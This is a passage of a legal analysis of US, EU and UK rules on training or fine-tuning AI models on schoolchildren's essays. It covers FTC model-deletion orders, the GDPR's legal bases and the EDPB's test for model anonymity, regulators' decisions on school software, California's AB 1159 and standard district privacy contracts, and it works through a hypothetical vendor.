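
This was the first COPPA case in which the FTC required a company to destroy algorithms, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The FTC had already used algorithmic disgorgement, also called model deletion, in other privacy cases, including one against the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

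Edmodo is the most relevant case for schools. It ran virtual classrooms where teachers could hold discussions and share materials. It collected students' names, email addresses, birth dates and phone numbers, along with persistent identifiers that it used for advertising. The FTC alleged that Edmodo relied on schools and teachers to authorize collection or obtain parents' consent, without giving them the information they needed. Teachers signing up for the free service saw a link to its terms but did not have to read them. The terms wrongly stated that teachers were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA.

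Edmodo also kept far more data than it needed. In March 2020 it held information from about 36 million student accounts, only one million of which were active, according to a report on the complaint by AllOnGeorgia, a local news site. The order included a $6 million penalty, which the government suspended because Edmodo could not pay. Edmodo neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and had already stopped operating in the United States.

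Under the order, Edmodo could rely on a school's permission only if it signed a written agreement with the school. The agreement had to limit personal information to educational purposes, describe what Edmodo would collect and how it would use it, and give the school "direct control". The order, unlike FERPA's regulations, defines that term as the school's ability to review a child's information, stop its further use and have it deleted. The school's representative also had to confirm that they had the authority to agree. A similar agreement would make the invented vendor's position clearer, although the order does not require one from other companies.

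The order's definition of a school caused some confusion. AASA, the US association of school superintendents, objected in *FTC Decision in EdModo Case Won't Impact District Operations* that companies might think only individual schools could give permission. The FTC's earlier guidance refers to districts. AASA and other national organizations asked the agency to amend the definition.

The FTC addressed AI training more directly in its case over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, in which Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in 2023. Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely, citing improvements to Alexa's speech recognition among its reasons. The FTC alleged that the recordings gave Amazon a valuable database for training Alexa to understand children, whose speech differs from adults'. School software companies have a similar reason to want children's essays. The complaint also accused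 Amazon of misleading users about whether it would delete voice transcripts, according to the U.S. District Court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2023).

Amazon denied breaking the law. MediaPost's *FTC Fines Amazon $25M Over Children's Voice Recordings* reported that the settlement required the company to delete some children's data and not use that data to train algorithms. This remedy prevents further training, whereas the Kurbo and Edmodo orders also required the companies to destroy models they had already built. The FTC warned other businesses not to "secretly use" customers' information, especially children's, to feed their algorithms.

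In the Alexa case, the FTC objected to indefinite retention, failures to delete and misleading promises. The case does not establish that training is always an improper purpose, and in 2025 the FTC accepted that companies may keep children's information to improve a service if they disclose this and set a deletion date. But the value of recordings for training does not justify keeping them forever.

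### What a model deletion order covers

A model deletion order aims to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data that it should not have used. The COPPA Rule does not automatically require this remedy, which the FTC has obtained through settlements. The U.S. Department of Justice filing lays out the steps that Edmodo had to take after the court entered the order:

1. Stop using, disclosing or benefiting from children's information that it had already collected, unless it got valid parental consent or school authorization.
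2. Within 60 days, destroy the information from accounts that had not provided this permission.
3. Within 90 days, report under oath how it had sought permission and how many accounts had agreed, refused or not replied.
4. Within 90 days, delete or destroy every affected model or algorithm, and confirm this under oath.
5. Keep material beyond these deadlines only if a legal duty or a government request required it, identify the reason, and confirm its destruction within 30 days after that duty ended.

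The order defined affected models as those that Edmodo had developed "in whole or in part" with information it had collected from children under 13 without valid permission. The definition sets no minimum share, so if the invented vendor were subject to the same order and had used even a few essays collected that way among its 20,000, the whole fine-tuned model could be affected. The FTC would not have to show that the model had memorized a child's work. The vendor therefore has a practical reason to record which essays it used and what permission covered each one.

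Edmodo could keep previously collected information if it obtained valid permission, but whether a model counts as affected depends on how the company originally collected the data. A vendor that asked parents for consent after training might therefore be able to keep the essays, but it would have a weak argument for keeping the model it had already trained on them.

A vendor that used LoRA could delete only the adapter, unless it had merged the adapter into the base model, in which case it would have to delete the merged version. It is less clear whether the vendor would also have to delete a second model trained on the first model's outputs. The order's phrase "in part" might cover the second model if those outputs contained children's information, but the order does not mention this situation.

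The order also might not cover every copy. It binds Edmodo, its employees and agents, and others who act with the company and know about the order. Similar wording might not cover another business that had independently downloaded a vendor's model. In version B, the FTC might need a separate order against the model provider.

There is little public evidence of how well this remedy works. According to legal commentary on JD Supra, the Kurbo order did not identify which algorithms it covered, or whether any existed. Edmodo had used children's data mainly for advertising. The two orders show that the FTC can obtain a broad deletion clause in a COPPA settlement, but neither is known to have led a company to destroy a language model fine-tuned on children's work.

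### Versions A and B for students under 13

If the ages of the 2,000 students are spread evenly, about two-thirds of them are under 13. The vendor must comply with both COPPA and FERPA when handling those students' essays. A parent's consent under COPPA would not necessarily meet FERPA's requirements for signed and dated consent, but a carefully written form could satisfy both laws.

In version A, the vendor could rely on a district's authorization if it trained the model for that district's students, explained the training in its notice and deleted the essays on schedule. If it intended to sell the model to other schools, getting verifiable parental consent would be safer, because the FTC might not accept the wider business use as educational. In either case, the vendor would need to deal separately with any essays it had collected before mentioning training.

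In version B, the FTC's commentary suggests that the vendor needs separate parental consent even if the provider trains only the vendor's model. The vendor might argue that sending the essays is not a disclosure because the provider is only supporting the vendor's internal operations. The Rule's list of internal operations includes maintaining a service and personalizing content, but not developing a model. The argument would fail if the provider also used the essays for its own models, because a company that supports internal operations may not use the data for anything else.

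It is also unclear whether a school could give this separate consent in place of parents. The amended Rule refers only to parents, but the FTC's guidance lets schools authorize educational uses. A district might therefore try to authorize a provider to build a model solely for the district's students. It could not give consent for a provider's general-purpose model, because that would be a commercial use beyond the service the school requested.

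The provider's own duties under COPPA are less certain than the vendor's. The FTC considered clarifying that the Rule covers companies that receive children's data from another service rather than from users directly, but dropped the change, partly because such companies would have trouble contacting parents. However, it said that a company in the advertising industry is directly liable if it receives a signal identifying a user as a child. A provider that knowingly accepts essays from under-13s should not assume that it has no responsibility. Before sending the essays, the vendor must check that the provider can keep them secure and get written assurances that it will.

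### Students aged 13 and 14

COPPA covers only information collected from children under 13. An essay that a child submitted at 12 probably remains covered after the child turns 13, because the Rule applies to information collected "from a child". To tell which essays are covered, the vendor would need to know how old each student was when submitting each one, which may be difficult if its records contain only a school year.

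COPPA's under-13 age limit could lead a vendor to train only on work by students 13 and older to avoid the cost of getting verifiable parental consent, even though a 13-year-old's essay may be just as personal as a 12-year-old's. FERPA would still protect these students' education records and give their parents the right to consent. State laws and the district's contract might impose further limits.

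The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices under its general consumer protection powers, which have no upper age limit. If a vendor promised not to train on students' essays and then used a 14-year-old's work, the agency could treat the promise as deceptive. In the Edmodo case, it used these powers alongside COPPA to challenge how the company had passed its responsibilities to schools. However, these powers do not give parents of teenagers a general right to approve training in advance.

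In August 2026, Congress was still debating COPPA 2.0, a proposal to extend COPPA's protections to teenagers, according to *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026), an article by Clym, a company that sells privacy compliance software.

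## European and UK data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Unlike FERPA and COPPA, it covers almost any use of personal data, by both schools and companies, whatever the person's age. Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein also apply it. The United Kingdom kept a similar version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU.

Europe has no separate children's privacy law like COPPA. Software companies sometimes use the informal term "GDPR-K" (K for "kids") for the parts of the GDPR that mention children, such as Article 8 on consent to online services and the duty to give children information in language they can understand. The GDPR's ordinary rules also apply to children, and they matter more for model training than the child-specific ones.

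Data protection law covers school essays. In *Nowak* (2017), a case from Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning should apply to a pupil's essay and the teacher's feedback on it, which are used to fine-tune a model that gives feedback.

### Who is the controller?

When a school buys writing software for its pupils, the school is normally the controller and the vendor is the processor. The vendor may use pupils' essays only on the school's documented instructions. If the vendor decides to use them for a purpose of its own, it becomes a controller for that use, whatever the contract calls it, and needs its own legal basis.

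A vendor might remain a processor if a school instructs it to build a model for the school's own classrooms. But a vendor that trains a model to sell elsewhere is pursuing its own purpose. The school cannot solve this by instructing the vendor to build a general product, because the school would then have to justify building that product as its own purpose.

### Public task and legitimate interests

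A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 before it starts processing personal data. Three could plausibly support training on pupils' essays: public task, legitimate interests and consent.

State-funded schools usually rely on public task for teaching and for the software that teaching requires. The task must have a basis in law, and using the data must be necessary for that task. A law that requires schools to educate children supports giving them feedback on their essays, but is much harder to read as requiring schools to supply training material for a commercial product. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests instead when they carry out their own tasks.

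A private vendor can try to rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, finalized its general guidance on this basis, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on November 10, 2026. The Board warns companies not to choose this basis automatically because it seems less restrictive than the others. A company must meet three conditions and document its assessment before processing the data. The Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested, applies the same conditions to AI models.

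The company must first have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly described and real. The EDPB gives the example of developing a conversational agent to assist users, so a writing-feedback tool should qualify. Keeping essays in case they prove useful for a future model would probably be too speculative.

The company must also need the personal data, and it fails this condition if it could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. The hypothetical vendor would have to explain why essays by paid adult volunteers or computer-generated essays would not work. It would also have to justify the quantity. The programming-feedback project described earlier fine-tuned its models on 1,903 examples, so a regulator might ask why this vendor needs 20,000 essays. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest that developers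 consider synthetic data before they collect personal data. The draft covers data taken from the internet, not school records, but the question of whether synthetic data would be enough arises for both.

Finally, the company's interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. Article 6 calls for particular care when they are children. According to the EDPB, regulators may consider how private the data is, how much there is per person and whether people could reasonably expect the use. The EDPB also counts benefits, including access to education, so a vendor could argue that better feedback helps pupils. But the children who wrote the essays may have left the school before the model is ready. They wrote them because a teacher told them to, and few would expect a company to use their homework to build a product.

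A company that relies on legitimate interests can strengthen its case with safeguards, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Removing names early, giving long notice and offering an opt-out that requires no reasons might all help. People also have a right to object, and the company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

Essays raise another problem, which the Board's opinion does not address. Article 9 prohibits using data that reveals health, religion, ethnic origin and certain other sensitive matters, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that this prohibition can cover an entire dataset if it contains even one sensitive item that the company could not separate out when it collected the data. A vendor with 20,000 children's essays almost certainly holds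 some that mention an illness or a religious festival. It might argue that it can filter those essays out before training, but it would need a reliable way to find them.

### Is training compatible with the original purpose?

Under Article 5(1)(b), an organization that collected data for one purpose may not use it for another that is incompatible with the first. Article 6(4) lists what to consider:

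- the link between the two purposes
- the context in which the organization collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes

The link between the original purpose and the new one is fairly close if the hypothetical vendor trains a model to comment on essays by pupils at the same school. It weakens if the vendor sells the model elsewhere, and almost disappears if a model provider uses the essays to improve a general chatbot. The context counts against the vendor in every case, since pupils cannot easily refuse to hand in their work. The Board's opinion leaves the question of compatibility to national regulators.

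A vendor might call its training "research", since the GDPR treats further use of data for scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, if suitable safeguards are in place. This argument would be weak for ordinary product development. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on scientific research in 2026 and took comments until June 25, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

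The compatibility test does not apply if the person consents to the new purpose or a sufficiently specific law permits it. A vendor that fails the test will therefore probably turn to consent.

### Consent, schools and Article 8

Consent under the GDPR must be specific, informed and freely given. People must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without being disadvantaged. According to the GDPR's recitals (its explanatory notes), consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the controller is a public authority.

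Schools have power over families that can make consent invalid. In 2019, Sweden's regulator fined a municipality whose upper secondary school had used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 students. The school had obtained consent, but the regulator did not accept it as a legal basis because the students depended on the school. Parents may worry that refusing will annoy a teacher or leave their child without software the rest of the class uses.

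Consent can still be valid in schools. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB gives the example of a school that asks to print students' photographs in a magazine. The students have a real choice if they can refuse without losing any education or services. By analogy, a vendor could ask parents for consent to training if every child got the same feedback whatever the parents decided. The request would have to be separate from the software's general terms.

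Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company relies on consent and offers an online service directly to a child. In that case, a parent must give or authorize consent if the child is under 16, though each country may lower that age to as little as 13. Ireland kept 16 and the UK chose 13.

Article 8 of the GDPR requires parental consent for only some uses of a child's data. It does not apply when a school relies on public task as its lawful basis, and it probably does not cover software that a vendor supplies through a school, because the vendor is not offering the service directly to the child. Even when a parent consents under Article 8, the consent is invalid if the family had no real choice.

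### Regulators' decisions on school software

Several national regulators have ruled on what large technology companies may do with data from schools. The Danish and Icelandic decisions dealt with companies' use of pupils' data for their own purposes, but none of the decisions below concerned training a language model.

The Danish dispute began in Elsinore, where schools used Google's Chromebooks and Workspace software. In July 2022, the regulator banned the municipality from processing personal data with Workspace until it had properly assessed the risks. The regulator also suspended data transfers to countries without adequate protection (EDPB, *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace*, 2022).

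The Danish regulator's order to 53 municipalities on January 30, 2024, was more relevant to model training. It found that they had no legal basis for passing some of the data they sent to Google, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Agency decision on Google Workspace Usage in Danish Schools*. The regulator accepted that Danish schools law let municipalities share pupils' data so that Google could provide the service and keep it secure, but not so that Google could maintain and improve Workspace for Education, the ChromeOS operating system and the Chrome browser, or develop new features for ChromeOS and Chrome.

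The municipalities' association then negotiated new terms under which Google would handle the data on the municipalities' instructions. In July 2024, the regulator accepted that the new terms dealt with the January order, although questions about Google's subcontractors remained. The schools could keep the software because the contract had changed, and the regulator did not fine Google.

The Danish regulator's decision is stricter than the US guidance on FERPA, which lets a vendor use identifiable student data to improve the service it already provides. The regulator objected to using pupils' data even for some improvements to existing products. It relied on Danish schools law, so another country's law might permit more. But a vendor that wants to fine-tune a model on European pupils' essays should not assume that delivering a service includes improving it.

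Iceland's regulator reached a similar conclusion about the municipality of Kópavogur on November 28, 2023. Google was processing pupils' data for its own purposes as well as on the municipality's instructions. The municipality could not show that Google's own purposes were compatible with providing compulsory education, the purpose for which it had collected the data. The regulator ordered the municipality to comply with the GDPR and fined it 3 million krónur, about €19,900. The EDPB's *Icelandic SA*, a summary of the decision, lists other failures, including an inadequate contract and unsafe transfers to the United States. It does not divide the fine among them, so the size of the fine is weak evidence of how seriously the regulator regarded the use of data for Google's own purposes.

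Austria's two decisions on Microsoft 365 Education are less directly relevant. Both followed complaints by a student represented by the privacy group noyb. In October 2025, the Austrian regulator found that Microsoft had not given the student enough information about her data when she asked for it. It also reprimanded her school and the education ministry for not telling her in advance how they would collect and share her data, as heise online's *Not allowed* reports.

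The second decision, in January 2026, concerned tracking cookies. noyb (2026) says Microsoft's documentation described them as analysing behaviour and collecting browser data for advertising. The regulator gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using them on the student without a legal basis. Microsoft told heise online that its product met all required standards.

Neither Austrian decision limits model training directly, but the cookie decision helps show who counts as the controller. Microsoft argued that it was only a contractor for the schools, but the regulator rejected this because Microsoft also used the data for its own purposes, such as "internal reporting and business modeling". A vendor that trains a commercial model on essays could expect to be treated as a controller too.

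### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a vendor would benefit from showing that its finished model contains no personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB says that a model is not necessarily anonymous just because it stores numbers instead of text. Its parameters can retain information about people in the training data, and someone may be able to extract that information.

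A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether intentionally or not. A low average risk would not be enough if a few children's essays were easy to recover. When assessing these risks, regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

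The assessment depends partly on who can use the model and what they already know. The EDPB would expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. A classroom product falls between the two. It may have few users, but a pupil's classmates could recognize a family story that would mean nothing to a stranger.

The Board also suggests evidence that a company could provide, including:

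- steps it took to remove personal data before training
- training methods that protect privacy, such as differential privacy
- tests against known attacks, which show only that the model resists those attacks
- the ratio of training data to model parameters, and how it affects the model

The invented vendor's model has about 125 parameters for every token of the essays, a ratio that would make it harder to claim that the model is anonymous. The EDPB sets no threshold, but the vendor would need good test results to support that claim. If it cannot document the claim, a regulator may find that it has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

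Some models cannot be considered anonymous because they are designed to reproduce personal data. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice. A general feedback model is not designed to do this, so whether it is anonymous depends on the evidence.

### What follows from unlawful training

If a vendor trains a model on essays without a legal basis, the consequences depend partly on whether the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers three situations.

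If a company trains a model unlawfully and then uses it while it still contains personal data, the regulator must decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful.

An organization that uses such a model but did not develop it should first check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. A school that buys a feedback model trained on another school's essays could therefore be at fault if it does not check.

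A developer may breach the GDPR when training a model, then make the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier breach should not affect it. The regulator can still penalize the developer for the training.

The FTC's order against Edmodo made no such exception for models that retain no personal data. European regulators still have wide discretion over remedies, which the Board says can include ordering the company to erase the training set or the model itself.

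### The Digital Omnibus and newer guidance

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on November 19, 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One new article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Another part of the package, which delayed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, took effect in July 2026, but the GDPR changes are still a proposal.

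The EU's member states opposed the new article on AI training in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on October 21, the Council, which represents them, approved a version of it as Article 88bis. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and that negotiations must wait for the European Parliament. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

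Supporters and critics disagree about how much the article would change. Cornelißen writes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and that the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. A training set could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen's reading fits better with the article's reference to legitimate interests, which already require a balancing test. But naming AI in the law could make regulators more reluctant to rule against companies.

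After a draft leaked in September, the European Trade Union Committee for Education, a federation of teachers' unions, published *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). The federation objected that the Council had removed safeguards from the Commission's version, including an exclusion for children. It accepted that the existing reference to children in Article 6 would remain, but considered this too weak to protect pupils.

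If Article 88bis becomes law, it would give a vendor a clearer legal basis for its own training, but it would not obviously overturn the Danish and Icelandic decisions. A school would still need a legal basis for letting the vendor train on the essays, and a processor would still have to follow the school's instructions. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a response to the Commission's original proposal, called a special AI provision unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interests in some cases.

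The European Data Protection Board announced on January 28, 2026, that it would draft guidelines on children's data (Digital Policy Alert, *European Data Protection Board announced guidelines on the processing of children's data*). It does not appear to have published them by early December, but its November guidelines on legitimate interests include a section on children.

### The UK's rules on data and copyright

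The UK GDPR raises the same questions about controllers, legal bases and compatible purposes. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), adds detail in its Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's code, which sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. Companies should put children's best interests first, collect only the data they need for the parts of a service that a child is actively and knowingly using, and not share children's data without a compelling reason.

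These standards make it difficult to hide model training inside a homework tool. A child who asks for comments on an essay is knowingly using the feedback feature, but is not knowingly taking part in model development. The code can apply to software that schools provide, although a vendor that only follows a school's instructions may fall outside it. A vendor that uses pupils' data to develop its own products has a much weaker case for exemption.

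The Department for Education says that suppliers' products in England should not use personal data for commercial purposes, including fine-tuning, unless the supplier has confirmed a lawful basis (*Generative AI*, its product safety standards, updated January 19, 2026). It notes the ICO's view that legitimate interests will probably be the relevant basis for generative AI products used by children. A supplier relying on that basis to train a model would still have to pass the balancing test.

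The copyright rules in the same document are stricter. Under UK law, pupils own the copyright in their original work. The Department expects suppliers to get permission before using it to train or fine-tune models or to improve their products. If the pupil is under 18, a parent or guardian must give permission. In *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, the Department also tells schools not to let anyone train generative AI on pupils' work without consent or a copyright exception.

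Copyright law can require permission to train on a child's essay even when data protection law does not. Removing the child's name and other details may make the essay anonymous, but the child still owns the copyright. A 15-year-old in England can consent to an online service using their personal data without a parent's approval, but the Department for Education expects a company to get a parent's permission before training on the same student's essay. A vendor that trains on essays paired with teachers' comments would also need permission for the comments, usually from the school, because employers generally own what teachers write as part of their job.

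The standards are guidance and do not create new offences, but the copyright and data protection laws behind them are binding. The standards may change. *Call for Submissions*, from AI in Education at Oxford University, mentions a public consultation on them planned for autumn 2026.

### The Irish school in the example

In version A, the hypothetical vendor trains the model on its own computers. If the Irish school asks for a model that serves only its own pupils, the vendor may be able to act as a processor. The school would have to show that the training was necessary for its teaching and assess the risks first. Keeping the Irish essays in a separate LoRA adapter, which the school could ask the vendor to delete, would help show that the school remained in control.

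If the vendor plans to sell the model, it becomes a controller for the training. The school then needs a legal basis for making the essays available, and the vendor needs one for using them. The decisions in Denmark and Iceland suggest that the school's teaching duties would not be enough. Legitimate interests are a doubtful basis for the vendor, because the essays are personal, the children who wrote them are 9 to 14 years old and the school required them to write. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took a particularly strict view in 2021, when it advised online services that rely on legitimate interests not to interfere with a child's best interests "at any level".

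The safest basis would be separate consent from parents. Article 8 probably does not apply to software that a school provides, but all the pupils are below Ireland's age limit of 16, so relying on their own agreement would be unwise. Parents would need to know that the vendor wanted to train a model and sell it to other schools, and that their child would get the same feedback if they refused. The consent should be explicit, because some essays will contain sensitive information. Parents could withdraw consent later, so the vendor should record which essays went into each version of the model.

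In version B, the vendor sends the essays to a model provider. A provider that trains only the school's model could act as a further processor if it had the school's authorization and a suitable contract. If the provider also trains its own models, it is a controller too, and parents' consent would have to name it and cover that use. A transfer to a provider outside the European Economic Area also needs legal safeguards, which both Elsinore and Kópavogur lacked.

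The vendor could raise its plans with Ireland's Data Protection Commission before it starts. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its voluntary discussions with companies about AI products before launch, which are separate from its formal investigations.

Irish families would also have stronger remedies than American families have under FERPA. They could complain to the Data Protection Commission about the school or the vendor, and could sue for compensation if a breach of the GDPR harmed them. The Commission could fine the vendor up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the GDPR's basic principles.

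## State laws and vendor contracts

In US schools, the contract between a district and a vendor usually determines whether the vendor may train a model on students' work. Under FERPA, a contract normally puts the vendor under the school's direct control. Under COPPA, a school can authorize only the uses that the vendor has told it about. A district can also enforce a contract in court, while a parent cannot sue under FERPA. Many states require particular clauses in these contracts, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches* explains.

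### Three state laws and product improvement

California passed the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) in 2014, and dozens of states have since passed similar laws. The law applies directly to software companies, which may not target advertising at students, sell their information or build profiles of them for purposes unrelated to school. But SOPIPA does not prohibit a company from using information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own product.

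This allowance is broader than the federal guidance on FERPA, which distinguishes between improving an existing service and creating a new one. A vendor could argue that fine-tuning a feedback model on students' essays both develops and improves its software. The allowance covers only the company's own site, service or application, so a model provider could not rely on it to use the essays for a general chatbot.

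New York took a stricter approach in Education Law 2-d, also passed in 2014. The state's regulations ban commercial uses of student data, which they define to include developing or improving products for students. A vendor's contract must state the exclusive purposes for which the vendor will use the data and what will happen to it when the contract ends. The district must publish this information for parents.

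The Illinois Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) resembles California's law but relies more on contracts. Since July 2021, schools have had to sign a written agreement with each company that receives their students' information and post those agreements online. Parents can therefore look up what a vendor promised, which may not appear in a FERPA disclosure log.

### California's ban on AI training

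On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1159, which amends SOPIPA to address AI training. Under the enacted text, posted on the legislation tracker GovBuddy as *AB 1159* (2026), a company may not knowingly use identifiable student information from its product to train generative AI or to develop any AI system. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, "train" includes fine-tuning, testing and validating by the system's developer. The ban on developing AI systems also covers software that scores essays but generates no text.

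The school provisions should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws signed in 2026. A new chapter for college students follows on July 1.

The amended law's training ban is in subdivision (b), but the law still contains the product-improvement allowance, under which subdivision (b) does not prohibit using information to develop or improve a company's product. Read literally, the law would let a vendor train its own feedback model on identifiable essays, and the ban would mainly stop training for other purposes.

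The bill's history suggests a stricter reading. CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026) reproduces earlier drafts that allowed training if it furthered a school purpose and benefited the school, an exception that legislators later removed. A California Assembly committee analysis describes amendments meant to clarify that companies and their contractors "can only use deidentified data" to train generative AI tools. No court has yet interpreted the text, but one would probably give weight to this history, because legislators had little reason to delete a narrow exception if a broader one already covered most vendors.

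Vendors can still use de-identified data, but under stricter conditions than FERPA's. Nobody should be able to link the data to a particular student, household or school, so removing children's names while keeping the school's would not be enough. The vendor must also give the district a chance to review its de-identification process before using the data. If the district reviews the process, the vendor needs its approval. The district does not have to conduct a review, so a vendor may be able to proceed without approval.

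Under AB 1159, students who suffer actual damages gain the right to sue for those damages or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and can sue on behalf of other students in the same position. In *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026), Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which sponsored the bill, presents this right as an answer to weak enforcement, because the existing law had led to only one public enforcement action in its first decade.

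The new right may be hard to use against model training. A family would have to show actual damage from a model that learned from a child's essay, even if the model never revealed anything about the child. The family must also give the company 60 days' notice, and an individual suit cannot continue if the company makes an "appropriate correction" in that time. The law does not specify how a company would correct a model it has already trained. Deleting the model could cost the company far more than deleting the essay.

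The news site Lookout reported that the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. The final law does not apply to general-audience services that are neither designed nor marketed for schools, even when students reach them with a school login.

An Illinois bill to amend SOPPA would prohibit AI training on student information unless it served school purposes or improved how the company's service works. Companies would keep much of the freedom that California appears to have removed. Another Illinois bill, SB 3735, would restrict training without explicit consent, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Neither Illinois bill appears to have become law. MultiState also lists a Vermont bill that would make education technology companies register each year and certify that they comply with privacy law.

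### The National Data Privacy Agreement

More than 13,000 US school districts buy software, and many have no lawyer to negotiate each contract. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of schools, state agencies and vendors, publishes a standard contract for them, the National Data Privacy Agreement. Version 2.2 of this contract dates from November 2025. Districts and vendors have signed more than 222,000 of the consortium's standard agreements since 2016, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*, a reference page on education law.

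Members of the consortium wrote the contract, formally titled the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, with a lawyer, Mark Williams. A district signs it alongside the vendor's ordinary terms of service. If the two conflict over student data, the national agreement prevails, so a broad "improvement" clause in the vendor's online terms cannot override a narrower limit in the agreement.

The vendor may use student data for "no purpose other than performing the Services" listed in an attachment, or as the district instructs. Whether this allows model training depends largely on how the vendor fills in the attachment. "Feedback on student writing" would not obviously include building a model for other customers, but "development of writing models" might. The vendor can later add products with new capabilities by notifying the district. The addition becomes part of the contract unless the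 district objects in writing within 30 days, so a busy district could accept a new AI feature without anyone deciding to.

All student data, including copies of it and essays students write in the software, belongs to the district "as between" the district and the vendor. This wording stops the vendor from claiming ownership but does not transfer a child's copyright to the district. Parents who want to see or delete an essay must go through the district, even if they contact the vendor first.

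The rules for de-identified data are much looser. The vendor may use it for "research, development, and improvement" of its educational products, even after the contract ends or the district asks for deletion. Its de-identification method must follow either federal education guidance or standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The vendor needs permission to give the data to another company, unless that company is a subcontractor bound by equivalent terms.

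The national agreement does not mention AI or machine learning (EdLaw, *NDPA v2.2 Standard*), so its general terms apply. Under these terms, a vendor needs the district's authorization to train a commercial model on identifiable essays. It can train on properly de-identified essays without telling the district if the model is part of an educational product.

Subcontractors must protect student data at least as strictly as the vendor does and may not sell it. The contract drafted by Williams and others allows click-through terms to serve as a subcontractor agreement, which suits small vendors that rent models from large AI companies. It does not require the vendor to name its subcontractors or to let the district reject one, so a district may not know which model provider receives its students' essays.

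The vendor must delete student data within 60 days of a written request or of the agreement's termination. De-identified copies are exempt, and the deletion clause does not mention models trained on the data. If a district discovered that a model could reproduce a student's essay, it could argue that the model still holds a copy, since the ownership clause covers all copies and "any portion" of student data.

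Under the audit clause, the vendor must arrange a security assessment every year and give the district a redacted copy on request. The assessment would normally test whether outsiders can break into the vendor's systems, but it need not check whether the vendor's own engineers copied essays into a training set. The clause also gives the district no right to inspect training records.

### Adding a ban on training

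Some districts and vendors have added their own AI terms. Wilson Language (2026), a literacy company, has published a Colorado agreement for its Acadience product that forbids using student data to train AI models. The agreement also deletes wording that allowed other uses "stated in the Service Agreement", so Wilson cannot add permitted uses through its ordinary terms. In Maryland, Prince George's County Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* requires vendors to disclose which models they use, where the training data came from and how they improve the model. A district could use these disclosures to ask about training before signing.

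The consortium's standard agreement contains a general offer that lets other districts in the state adopt the same terms by signing one form. According to Access 4 Learning's *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), the usage guide from the consortium's parent organization, a district loses this option if it negotiates its own changes. The vendor must then sign separately with every district, which gives it a reason to refuse the changes.

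A state's group of districts can avoid this problem by approving the change for all its members. It could also put a ban in the state supplement, but Access 4 Learning's *NDPA v2* says supplements should contain only terms that specific laws require. California's new law should make such a ban possible in that state's supplement. In a state without such a law, districts would have to agree on a modified contract or negotiate one by one.

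### The Microsoft standard

The standard that Microsoft signed in September 2026 with the American Federation of Teachers' National Academy for AI Instruction starts with a ban on training. It forbids using students' and educators' prompts, files or "any derivative thereof" to train, benchmark or improve any AI model. Its broad definition of training would include low-rank adaptation (LoRA), because the added weights change how the model behaves.

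The ban also applies to de-identified and aggregated data, which the national agreement leaves open. For a parent who doubts that anyone can reliably anonymize a child's writing, this is the standard's most valuable feature. Student data also may not be "source material" for synthetic data, so a company cannot have a model imitate real essays and then train on the imitations. It may train on synthetic essays made without student data.

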